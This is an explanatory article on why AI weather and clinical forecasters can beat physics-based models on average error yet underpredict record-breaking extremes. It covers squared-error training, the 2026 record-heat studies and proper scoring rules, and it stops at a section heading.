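# AI forecasts of extreme events: average skill and tail failure in weather and medicine

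## How a forecast can improve on average and get worse in rare events

A machine-learning forecaster is a program that learns from past records to predict something not yet known, such as tomorrow's temperature in Paris, the level of a river, or the chance that a hospital patient will die within a day. Developers usually judge it by its average error over many test cases. Extreme outcomes, which form the *tail* of the range of possibilities, are by definition a small share of those cases. A forecaster can therefore have a lower average error than others and still do worse in the tail, where a wrong forecast often does the most harm.

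Weather is the most closely studied example. In April 2026 Zhang and colleagues concluded that a physics-based model forecasts record-breaking weather better than AI models do (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Other researchers have since disputed what that comparison shows. The dispute is largely about how the two kinds of model work and what a single-number forecast is supposed to represent.

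### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based model solves the equations of fluid flow and heat on a grid that covers the globe. It approximates clouds and other processes too small for the grid. Forecasters first estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere by blending new observations with a short forecast from the previous run. The computer then steps the equations forward in time. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing global weather models, uses the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) system as its main baseline. Forecasters typically regard this system as the best of its kind. Its single high-resolution forecast, HRES, has a grid spacing of about 9 km and extends ten days ahead.

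An AI weather model learns from past weather instead of solving physical equations. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network of the same name from Google DeepMind. The network takes in two states of the global atmosphere, the current one and the one six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state holds 227 values (temperature, wind, humidity and so on, mostly at many heights) for each of about a million grid points. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast six hours at a time, up to ten days. During training, the developers adjusted the network's 36.7 million internal numbers to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the weather of 1979–2017, first over a single step and eventually over twelve.

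Once trained, GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, while HRES takes around an hour. Lam and colleagues compared the two on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and *lead time* (how far ahead a forecast looks). GraphCast had the lower root mean square error (RMSE) on 90% of them. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

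"The weather of 1979–2017" here means ERA5, a reconstruction on which most AI weather models train. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on reanalysis explains that ECMWF reruns a modern forecasting system over the past and blends its short forecasts with observations from the time, which fills the gaps between weather stations. ERA5 goes back to 1940 and, according to *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, has hourly values on a 31 km grid, produced with the version of ECMWF's model in use in 2016. An AI model trained on ERA5 therefore learns its physics from ECMWF's model, including that model's errors. Rasp and colleagues warn that ERA5's rainfall values sometimes differ greatly from gauge measurements.

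### Single forecasts and ensembles

HRES and GraphCast are both *deterministic*, meaning they predict one future state without estimating its uncertainty. But the atmosphere is chaotic, and tiny errors in the starting state grow until they make the forecast unreliable, as the Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?* explains. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states to produce an *ensemble* forecast. If 10 of 50 runs predict temperatures above 35 °C in London, the raw forecast probability is 20%. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the IFS ensemble, consists of 50 such altered runs and one unaltered "control" run, and also varies the model's approximations from run to run.

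ECMWF refined the ensemble's grid to 9 km in 2023, which removed the reason for calling one run "high-resolution". In the system upgrade of May 2026, it merged HRES with the control run under the name ENS Control, though most published comparisons still use the name HRES.

ECMWF (2025), in *ECMWF's ensemble AI forecasts become operational*, also announced an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts, to run alongside the physics-based system. It is trained by scoring a set of forecasts against the outcome, whereas GraphCast is trained by scoring one forecast at a time. ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and of Pangu-Weather, a deterministic model from Huawei, with the same May 2026 upgrade. Much of the published evidence about AI and extreme weather concerns those two models, so it describes an older generation.

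### From a patient's record to a risk

Clinical prediction models apply the same principle. Developers collect the records of past patients and choose a time in each hospital stay, say 8 a.m. on the second day. The inputs are what the staff knew by then: age, diagnoses, heart rate, blood pressure, and laboratory results. The label is 1 if the event of interest, such as death or transfer to intensive care, happened within a set period after that time, and 0 otherwise.

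Logistic regression, the simplest kind of model, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that give high numbers to patients with label 1 and low numbers to the rest. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function. The output for a new patient is a risk, such as 0.08, and the hospital sets the risk at which the software alerts a nurse. Some medical models instead forecast a quantity, such as blood glucose half an hour ahead, and these resemble the weather models more closely.

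### What an average leaves out

Suppose that 99% of cases are ordinary and 1% are rare. An old model has an RMSE of 2.0 in the ordinary cases and 3 in the rare ones. A new model brings the ordinary error down to 1.8, but its error in the rare cases is 5. Over all cases together:

old model: √(0.99 × 2.0² + 0.01 × 3²) = √4.05 ≈ 2.01

new model: √(0.99 × 1.8² + 0.01 × 5²) ≈ √3.46 ≈ 1.86

The overall RMSE has improved by nearly 8%, while the error in the rare cases has grown by two thirds. The rare-case error would have to pass 9.2, about three times its old value, before the overall RMSE rose above its old value. RMSE is comparatively sensitive to rare-case failures like these because squaring gives large errors extra weight. If the same numbers were average absolute errors, the rare-case figure could reach almost 23 before the overall average rose above its old value.

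The medical version is cruder. If 2 patients in 100 deteriorate, software that never raises an alarm is right 98% of the time.

This arithmetic shows that the pattern can occur, but not why a better model would lose accuracy in the tail in particular. One reason is squared-error training.

### What squared-error training aims at

Call the uncertain outcome Y, and let m be the average of everything that could happen given what is known now, each possibility weighted by its probability. Statisticians call m the *conditional mean*. For any single forecast x,

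x − Y = (x − m) + (m − Y).

Square both sides and take the average over the possible outcomes. The cross term is 2(x − m) times the average of (m − Y), and that average is zero because m is the mean. This leaves

average of (x − Y)² = (x − m)² + variance of Y.

The forecaster cannot change the variance, and the other term reaches its minimum of zero when x = m. So the best forecast under squared error is the conditional mean, and a network trained on squared error moves towards it as far as its data and design allow. Under absolute error the best forecast is the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, treats both as cases of a general rule that the best single-number forecast depends on how it is scored, and it makes little sense to ask for a forecast without saying which score will apply.

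A small example shows what this does to extremes. On certain summer days the information available today implies a 90% chance of 30 °C tomorrow and a 10% chance of 40 °C. The conditional mean is 31 °C. That forecast has an expected squared error of 9, against 10 for a forecast of 30 °C and 90 for a forecast of 40 °C. If the local record stands at 38 °C, the forecaster who always says 31 will miss every record, despite knowing the exact odds. (Under absolute error the best forecast is the median, 30 °C, and the hot outcome leaves no trace at all.)

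A second forecaster might instead draw each day's forecast at random from the possible temperatures, with the correct probabilities. This forecaster predicts 40 °C on a tenth of days, as often as it occurs, but mostly on the wrong days. The expected squared error is 18, exactly double that of forecasting the conditional mean. HRES is closer to this second forecaster, since a single physical run simulates one way the weather could go. It is therefore at a disadvantage on RMSE, while forecasts of the conditional mean are at a disadvantage in predicting records.

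In general, over a long series of days, the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the conditional means plus the average variance of the outcomes around those means. Perfect conditional-mean forecasts therefore vary less than the weather does, unless the weather is perfectly predictable. An individual forecast can still be too high (in the example, it is one degree too warm on nine days in ten), but the series as a whole understates both high and low extremes.

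The shortfall usually grows with lead time because uncertainty grows. It also appears on forecast maps. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, averaging the two possibilities gives a weak, wide storm over both paths. Lam and colleagues found that adding steps to the squared-error objective improved GraphCast at longer lead times but also made its forecasts blurrier. The equations behind HRES do not cause this blurring. When the researchers blurred both models' forecasts by the amount that minimised each model's error, GraphCast still outperformed HRES on 88% of the targets, so blurring explains only a little of its lead.

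Physics-based forecasts can also be smoothed. Rasp and colleagues averaged the 50 altered runs of the physics-based ensemble into a single forecast. At longer lead times, that average had a lower RMSE than HRES, although it "does not represent a realistic forecast".

*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) reports that Pangu-Weather had the lowest overall RMSE of the models compared. Yet its day-ahead forecasts of one tornado-related quantity had almost no average bias and a spread 9.7% too narrow, which weakened both tails. The study attributes this to the training objective, a weighted absolute error.

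### Five possible explanations

When a model does badly in rare events, the training target is only one possible cause. At least four others are plausible, and more than one can contribute in the same case.

Developers can test whether the training target causes the shortfall by asking whether a perfect model with the same objective would fall short in the same way. The 31 °C forecaster would, so more data could not help. If the shortfall disappears when they train a model to predict the full range of outcomes with their probabilities, the target was probably the cause. In a risk model, the outcome is coded 0 or 1, so its conditional mean is the probability that the event occurs. The squared-error target is therefore harmless in itself, and the results depend on whether the probabilities are right and where the hospital sets its alarm.

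A second possible cause is a scarcity of examples, which Olivetti and Messori list in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* among the reasons why average skill need not carry over to the tail. Training adjusts a network to reduce total error, and a handful of extreme days contributes little to the total. However, rare outcomes are not always hard to predict. In *ClimateLearn* (2023), a software library for testing weather and climate models, one network had a three-day temperature RMSE of 1.50 on the normal test data and 1.33 on a selection of extreme cases. The paper's hypothesis is that the temperatures were unusual overall but not unusual given the conditions just before them. For example, it is easy to predict that a heatwave already under way will last another day. The questions to investigate are therefore how many comparable situations the training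 data contained and whether adding or removing some of them changes the forecasts.

The network itself may also have a ceiling. Some designs pass their internal signals through functions that flatten out, so that beyond a certain point a larger input no longer produces a larger output. One way to check for this is to test whether the output levels off as the inputs become more extreme, even below the highest values in the training data. Sebastian Engelke, a co-author of the April 2026 record study, told Tandon that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range" of their training data. That could come from a built-in ceiling or from a lack of examples. More data would help if examples are lacking, but might do nothing about a built-in ceiling.

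Conditions may also differ from those in the training data. Heat records fall more often as the climate warms, and in the 2021 heatwave in north-western North America some were broken by as much as 5 °C. A clinical model may be used in a hospital with older patients or different treatment habits than the one it was trained on. Researchers call such cases *out-of-distribution*. To test this explanation, one can check whether the model predicted extremes well in the period or hospital it learned from but not elsewhere. If it never predicted them well, a change in conditions cannot be the main reason.

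The remaining possibility is that the test produced the failure. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the lead author of the April record study, lists the choices that testers have to make, including the definition of an extreme, the score and the record of what really happened. Each choice can bias the result. HRES and ERA5 start from different estimates of the same atmosphere, so judging HRES against ERA5 gives it an error before its forecast begins. Lam and colleagues therefore judged HRES against its own starting states, a dataset known as HRES-fc0. Starting an AI model from ERA5 can favour the AI model, because ERA5's estimate for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours later, while the HRES estimate uses observations from only up to three hours later. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue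 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that comparing a conditional mean with a single physical run is not like-for-like either.

Testing a forecast only on cases with extreme outcomes can make it look biased even if it is unbiased overall. The 31 °C forecaster has an average error of zero over all days but is nine degrees too low on every day that reached 40 °C. *Beyond the record* (2026) makes the general point that even an ideal conditional-mean forecast can show a growing bias as testers select more extreme outcomes. Statisticians call the wider problem the *forecaster's dilemma*, and they prefer *proper scores*, under which a forecaster does best by stating the true probabilities. The ranking behind any reported failure might therefore change in a test that fixed its thresholds in advance, counted false alarms as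 well as misses, and compared forecasts of the same kind.

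## Record-breaking heat, cold and wind: the test that the physics-based model won

Early evidence on AI forecasts of unprecedented weather was mixed and came mostly from single events. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, on two heatwaves and a winter storm.

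### Two heatwaves and a winter storm

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest reached 49.6 °C, beating Canada's national record by 4.6 °C, and more than 1,400 people died. None of the models forecast it well, and none was clearly the best in the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland. In those cells, each model's worst errors were at least twice the typical error of a ten-day HRES forecast, which is about 3 °C in Vancouver and Seattle and nearly 4 °C in Portland.

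Across the wider region on the three hottest days, though, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models in forecasts up to six and a half days ahead. In the summer of 2022, when the region had no extreme heatwave, the AI models had done better. Pasche and colleagues suggest that extrapolation may explain the change, but they warn that the sample is small. When the heat broke, however, HRES was worse than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather at predicting the drop in temperature.

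For the winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021, by contrast, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had substantially lower errors than HRES in forecasting wind chill. Wind chill is how cold the air feels given its temperature and the wind. All the models struggled with the coldest days in College Station, and FourCastNet's long-range forecasts were sometimes more than 40 °C off.

The third case was the humid heatwave in India and Bangladesh in April 2023, when the danger came from heat and moisture together. None of the AI models predicted humidity at ground level, so the researchers substituted humidity at a pressure level close to the surface. By this measure, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather underestimated the heat stress over Bangladesh more than HRES did. However, ERA5 and HRES-fc0 differed considerably in ground-level humidity, so the true size of the errors is uncertain.

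Pasche and colleagues call such case studies anecdotal. They also suggest that some disasters may do so much damage because the official forecasts missed them. If so, choosing events by their damage would make HRES look worse than it is.

Olivetti and Messori avoided some of these problems with a larger sample, using forecasts for the whole of 2020 and counting values beyond a high or low percentile as extreme. They started HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from the same initial state and judged all three against ERA5. The AI models could compete with HRES on extremes in most regions, and did best on temperatures near the tropics and at short lead times. But most of these extremes were moderate. The hottest 5% of a year at any one place is about 18 days, and four decades of training data contain hundreds of such days.

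### A quarter of a million records

Three of the researchers who wrote the case studies then joined Erich Fischer, a climate scientist at ETH Zurich, to test the models on weather beyond anything in the training period. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) defines records separately for each grid cell and calendar month. A later value counts as a record if it is above the highest temperature, below the lowest temperature or above the highest wind speed in the ERA5 data for that cell and month in 1979–2017. With four values a day, the limit for a cell in California in August is based on about 4,800 past values.

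Because each month has its own limit, an exceptionally mild January day can be a heat record. The limits stay fixed after 2017 because the purpose was to go beyond the training data, and the developers had not retrained most of the models. A 2020 temperature above the limit therefore counts as a record even if 2019 was hotter.

The researchers tested forecasts for 2018 and 2020 at midnight and noon Greenwich time, over all land except Antarctica. The 2020 test included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the combinations of land cell and test time that year, too few to have much effect on a global average.

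They compared HRES with the deterministic AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They also included "operational" variants of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from ECMWF's real-time analysis instead of ERA5. In the main comparison, they judged the ordinary AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, as is common in the field.

### The ranking reverses

Across all land data for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, while Pangu-Weather did not. For wind speed, all three AI models beat HRES at nearly all lead times. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated only the record-breaking events, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in the first few days and narrowed after day five.

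The errors were also much larger in absolute terms. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues plot temperature RMSE on an axis that ends at 4 °C for all data and at 8 °C for heat records.

Most of the AI models' error on records came from bias, meaning a consistent error in one direction. Every model's bias was fairly small over the whole year, but on records the AI models predicted heat that was too mild, cold that was not cold enough and wind that was too weak. This bias grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES slightly underestimated heat and wind records, but far less than the AI models did, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

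The AI models also predicted too few records in total. HRES predicted about as many as HRES-fc0 contained, though it predicted slightly more heat records at short lead times.

A model can predict the right number of records but in the wrong places. Suppose 100 records are set and a model predicts 50, of which 40 come true. Its *recall*, the share of real records it predicted, is 40%. Its *precision*, the share of its predicted records that came true, is 80%. A model whose forecasts are too mild will tend to have low recall, but it may still rank the days correctly, with the real records among its hottest forecasts.

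To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down by the same multiple of their usual local variability. Shifting them up turns more forecasts into predicted records, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Repeating the count with many shifts gives a curve of precision against recall. HRES had a better curve than GraphCast and the other two AI models for heat, cold and wind at every lead time shown. Lam and colleagues had found that GraphCast performed better than the physics-based model on more moderate extremes.

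### What the training target can explain

GraphCast is trained towards the conditional mean, so it is unsurprising that it predicted too few records and that its shortfall grew with the margin by which records were broken. Wessel and colleagues go further and attribute the lower RMSE of a single physics-based run on records to the same cause, because such a run does not shrink towards the mean.

The arithmetic supports only part of that argument. In the earlier example of a 90% chance of 30 °C and a 10% chance of 40 °C, the mean forecast of 31 °C has a squared error of 81 on the days that reach 40 °C. Now suppose that a physics-based run behaves like an independent random draw from the same odds. On those same days it predicts 40 °C a tenth of the time and 30 °C otherwise:

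average forecast: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 30 = 31 °C

average squared error: 0.1 × 0² + 0.9 × 10² = 90

Whatever the odds, the random draw is as biased as the mean on the record days, and its squared error is larger. So if HRES were a random draw and GraphCast the exact mean of the same possibilities, selecting the records would not give HRES a smaller bias or RMSE. The training target can explain why the AI models predicted too few records, but not, by itself, why HRES did better on both measures.

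That leaves at least three possible explanations. The AI models may fall short of the true conditional mean in record conditions, which would be a real failure. HRES may have more information, since it takes in a much larger set of inputs than the AI models do, as Olivetti and Messori note. Or the choice of reference may have favoured HRES.

### Checks on the result

In one of several checks, Zhang and colleagues selected cases by the forecasts instead of by what happened, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma. They kept only the cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had predicted a record. This set was much smaller, but HRES still did better. A forecast of the true conditional mean, made with the same information, should have the lower squared error on any set of cases chosen from the forecasts alone, but the operational GraphCast had the higher error. The training target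 alone therefore does not explain this result either, although a difference in inputs or a bias in the reference still could.

The choice of reference data is harder to rule out as an explanation for HRES's win. The main comparison used ERA5 to identify the records but scored HRES against HRES-fc0. In those cases, HRES-fc0 is slightly less extreme than ERA5 for heat and cold, which gave HRES a somewhat easier target. The AI models also had an advantage, because ERA5's midnight and noon values incorporate later observations. Zhang and colleagues point out that HRES won despite this.

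They also tested HRES and the operational AI models against a single reference, HRES-fc0, and HRES won again. But HRES-fc0 contains a very different set of records, because the limits still come from ERA5:

| Records in 2020 | According to ERA5 | According to HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | 170,136 |
| Cold | 32,991 | 109,155 |
| Wind | 53,345 | 338,235 |

HRES-fc0 has more than three times as many cold records as ERA5 and more than six times as many wind records. Zhang and colleagues suggest its finer grid may be the reason. A finer grid can show a cold valley or a windy ridge that ERA5 averages away. If so, many of the extra "records" reflect the switch between datasets rather than unprecedented weather. HRES, which forecasts on the same fine grid, would have an advantage in predicting them.

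Even the heat records, which are similar in number in ERA5 and HRES-fc0, may not be the same events. In data for 2022, Wessel and colleagues found that only about half of the heat records in ERA5 were also records in HRES-fc0. *Beyond the record* re-examined the deterministic forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the reference can reverse the ranking of models. This is the most serious doubt about the result. A comparison with weather stations would help to settle it, but Zhang and colleagues leave that to future work.

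Other checks are more conclusive. HRES also won in 2018, when the tropical Pacific was shifting from La Niña to El Niño, the opposite of its shift in 2020. These shifts strongly affect where temperature records fall. HRES stayed ahead under a stricter definition of a record, which compares each day with the 31 days around it instead of with its calendar month and reduced the number of heat records in 2020 to 90,471. It also stayed ahead when only the most extreme record in each cell and month was counted.

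The original test used midnight and noon Greenwich time and included few or no records in South America, Southeast Asia and Australia, probably because those times miss the hottest hours there. The researchers repeated the test using 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Greenwich time. This added records in those regions, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

The 162,751 heat records represent far fewer independent events, because one heatwave can cover thousands of neighbouring grid cells. The published confidence bands are therefore probably too narrow. The study also leaves out precipitation, for which ERA5 is less reliable.

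### An implicit cap?

Zhang and colleagues see the results as strong evidence that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They argue that these models contain no physical laws and essentially interpolate between the weather patterns of 1979–2017. Historical records don't limit the equations in HRES in this way. They think the nearly linear growth of the bias suggests an "implicit cap" on AI forecasts around the most extreme value in the training data.

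A network with a hard cap at the old record would never predict a new one, and it would fall short of each new record by at least the margin by which the old one was broken. The AI models did predict some records, and the check that selected cases by forecast depended on those predictions, so the paper describes the cap as soft. But a soft cap is difficult to distinguish from a forecast of the conditional mean, because both fall further short as the weather becomes more extreme. The gap between the AI models and HRES is therefore better evidence of a real weakness than the slope of the AI models' bias.

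The GraphCast forecasts for 2020 came from a version that Google DeepMind trained on data up to 2019, so some of the 2020 "records" may lie within the range of its training data, if the same cell was hotter in 2018 or 2019. According to Zhang and colleagues, the operational GraphCast was also trained on HRES-fc0 data from 2016–2021, which includes the test year. If this applies to the forecasts in the study, the model had already trained on the 2020 records and still did worse than HRES on them, so a lack of examples cannot fully explain the result. The 2018 test of the ordinary GraphCast avoids this overlap because that version's training data ended in 2017.

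A temperature that breaks a local record may also appear elsewhere in the network's training data. A temperature that is unprecedented in one cell in March may be ordinary there in April, or in March a few hundred kilometres further south, and the network trains on all these places and months together. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented 2024 rainfall in Dubai well, perhaps because the weather resembled earlier extremes in other regions. A record by their definition is a new value for its place and month, but the weather pattern behind it may not be new.

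The study used existing forecasts and did not retrain any model, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. As possible remedies, Zhang and colleagues propose adding simulated extremes to the training data, building physical laws into the networks, and borrowing methods from the statistics of extremes. Until such changes are shown to work, they want weather services to keep running physics-based models alongside AI. "For high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI," Zhang says in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's press release, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026).

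The researchers also expected probabilistic AI models, which predict a range of outcomes, to have similar trouble with records. These models avoid the smoothing that comes from training a model to predict the mean, but they learn from the same ERA5 data. The study did not test this expectation because it covered only deterministic models, and the slides of May 2026 describe the evaluation of probabilistic ones as ongoing. In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues and *Beyond the record* both reported such tests. In their main comparisons, the probabilistic AI models forecast heat records better than the physics-based ensemble did.

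## How to score forecasts of rare events

The record study of April 2026 and the two studies of October 2026 reached different conclusions partly because they scored forecasts differently, which alone can reverse a ranking. The April study mainly measured errors on records that had occurred, while the October studies scored all forecasts, including those for ordinary days.

### The forecaster's dilemma

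People often evaluate forecasts only after a disaster. A forecaster can then look good by always predicting disaster, because nobody checks the false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the trial that followed the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake as one example. The earthquake killed 309 people, and in 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter after trying them for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

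A simulation of 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 demonstrates the problem. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, which accounts for a third of the variance, and a random part. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and uses it as the forecast. An "extremist" also knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
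|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's error is ten times that of the perfect forecaster. On the highest 5%, it is about a quarter smaller.

The reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the random part of the outcomes small enough, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extremes. The dilemma should therefore distort scores for ten-day weather forecasts more than for one-day forecasts. In the April record study, HRES's lead was largest in the first few days, so the dilemma probably doesn't fully explain that lead.

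### How far a perfect forecast falls short

The size of the distortion is easy to calculate for a normal distribution. Suppose that, given what is known today, tomorrow's temperature Y has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The perfect conditional-mean forecast is μ. We then keep only the days on which Y exceeds the threshold μ + aσ, where a is the number of standard deviations above the mean.

Write Y = μ + σZ, where Z has a standard normal distribution with density φ and cumulative probability Φ. On the selected days the forecast falls short by σZ, so the average shortfall is σ times the average of Z when Z is greater than a:

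average of Z above a = ∫ₐ^∞ zφ(z) dz ÷ (1 − Φ(a)).

The density φ(z) is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so its slope is −zφ(z). The integral is therefore just φ(a), and

average shortfall = σφ(a) ÷ (1 − Φ(a)).

This comes to about 0.8σ at a = 0, 1.5σ at a = 1, 2.4σ at a = 2 and 3.3σ at a = 3. If σ is 2 °C, a flawless forecast will look about 3 °C too cool on days more than one standard deviation above the mean, and nearly 5 °C too cool on days more than two above. The shortfall grows almost linearly with a, even though the calculation sets no upper limit on the forecast.

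*Beyond the record* proves, without assuming a normal distribution, that for a fixed state of knowledge, raising the threshold never reduces the average shortfall. Real tests combine many places and days with different degrees of uncertainty, so their curves may not rise as smoothly.

The simulation by Lerch and colleagues combines different situations. When the outcome is y, the perfect forecast averages y/3, so it falls short by two thirds of y on average. Two thirds is also the unpredictable share of the variance. In this setting, even a perfect mean forecast would therefore produce the straight-line increase in error that the April study read as a sign of an "implicit cap".

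The line's slope is more informative. If forecasts have a hard ceiling, each degree above it adds a full degree to the shortfall. In a simulation of this kind, a perfect mean forecast falls short by only the unpredictable share of each degree, which should be small one day ahead.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. His example is a supermarket that forecasts average sales for thousands of products. Every product that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so it looks over-forecast however good the forecasts were. A fair test checks whether the products with a forecast of about five sales sold five on average. For weather, one would collect all the days with a forecast near 38 °C and check whether they averaged 38 °C.

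This check reveals bias, but a forecaster can pass it without being useful, for example by predicting the long-term average every day. It also can't be applied to forecasts of 40 °C if a model never makes them. Comparing forecasters also requires a score that improves when they distinguish dangerous days from ordinary ones.

### Scoring a probability

The simplest such score for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't,

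Brier score = (p − o)².

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers average the score over all cases, and lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. The Brier score is therefore proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.9. But if testers keep only the cases in which the event happened, the forecast of 100% scores 0, the best possible score.

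Brier scores for rare events are small even if the forecaster never predicts the event. If a record falls in one case out of a thousand, a forecaster who always gives it zero probability has an average Brier score of 0.001. Researchers therefore usually report a skill score, 1 − (model's score ÷ reference score). A skill of 20% means the model's score is 20% lower than the reference's. In the weather studies, the reference is often the IFS ensemble. Skill can also rise because the reference's score got worse.

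The Brier score ignores severity: a record broken by 0.1 °C and one broken by 5 °C count the same. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole range of outcomes. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, and let 1[y ≤ z] equal 1 if the actual outcome y is at or below z, and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz, over all values of z.

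Calculating the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for a temperature forecast amounts to calculating a Brier score at every possible temperature threshold and adding them up. The result is in degrees. For a forecast of a single value, it equals the absolute error.

The threshold-weighted CRPS is the same integral restricted to values above a threshold t:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz.

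For cold extremes, the integral covers the values below the threshold t instead. The score remains proper because testers fix t before they know the outcome and average over all cases, whether or not a record was set.

### A worked example

*Beyond the record* illustrates the score with a normal forecast distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, at a place where the record is 40 °C. The forecast probability of a new record is about 84%.

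Suppose the temperature reaches 43 °C. The Brier score for the forecast of a record is (0.84 − 1)² ≈ 0.03, which is low because the forecaster was right to expect one. The threshold-weighted CRPS is about 1.45 °C. Nearly all of it comes from the range between 40 °C and 43 °C, because the forecaster gave too much probability to temperatures below 43 °C.

Now suppose the temperature reaches only 38 °C. The Brier score is 0.84² ≈ 0.71. The threshold-weighted CRPS is about 0.60 °C, all of it from the probability the forecast placed above the record. It would be the same at 39.9 °C, because differences below the threshold don't count. The ordinary CRPS, which includes them, is 2.44 °C.

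Two other forecasts show why testers need both days with a record and days without one. One assigns zero probability to a record. The other is exaggerated, centred on 43 °C with the same standard deviation of 1 °C.

| Forecast | Score if 43 °C occurs | Score if 38 °C occurs | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of a record | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Mean 41 °C | 1.45 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
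| Mean 43 °C | 0.23 | 2.44 | 1.34 |

The exaggerated forecast easily scores best when only record days are counted, and the forecaster who rules out a record scores best when only ordinary days are counted. When all days are counted and both outcomes are equally likely, the middle forecast scores best.

A model may get a better average score than its rival by raising fewer false alarms, even if it predicts the records themselves no better. *Beyond the record* therefore splits each average between cases that passed the threshold and cases that did not. It also reports the ordinary CRPS, because the score leaves out everything below the threshold.

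The number of forecasts in an ensemble also affects its score. With 50 members, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, and chance variation among the members adds to the score. Both October studies use "fair" versions of these scores, which correct for size so that an ensemble of 64 does not beat one of 50 just by being larger.

### Calibration in the tail

A proper score reflects both how well forecasts separate risky situations from safe ones and how closely their probabilities match how often the events happen, which is called calibration. A forecaster may be well calibrated overall but unreliable for extremes, because extremes contribute little to the overall figures.

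Wessel and colleagues define tail calibration with two conditions, one for how often extremes occur and one for how severe they are. Under the first, the average forecast probability of passing the threshold should match how often outcomes pass it. Researchers check this with an occurrence ratio, but the two October studies define it in opposite ways. Wessel and colleagues divide the observed number of events by the forecast number, so a value above 1 means the model predicted too few. *Beyond the record* divides the forecast number by the observed number, so a value above 1 means the model predicted too many. If a model's probabilities add up to 50 records and 100 occur, the ratio is 2 under the first definition and 0.5 under the second.

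A model can have a ratio of 1 and still be miscalibrated. For example, it could predict twice the actual number of records in Africa and far too few in Asia, yet get the global total right.

The second condition concerns the days that did pass the threshold. For each of these, researchers ask where the outcome fell within the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold:

(F(y) − F(t)) ÷ (1 − F(t)).

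In the worked example, an outcome of 43 °C gives (0.977 − 0.159) ÷ 0.841 ≈ 0.97, so the forecaster gave a 97% chance that the temperature would be below 43 °C if it broke the record. One value proves nothing, but if the forecasts are right, the values from many records should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 1 means that the forecasts understate severity. Selecting by outcome is harmless here because the calculation restricts the forecast to the same range as the outcomes.

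Wessel and colleagues also count how many records lay above every member of an ensemble, which shows how often a forecaster would have had no warning of a value that high. This count is not a proper score, because a forecaster could improve it by making the ensemble too wide.

### Comparing models that give a single value

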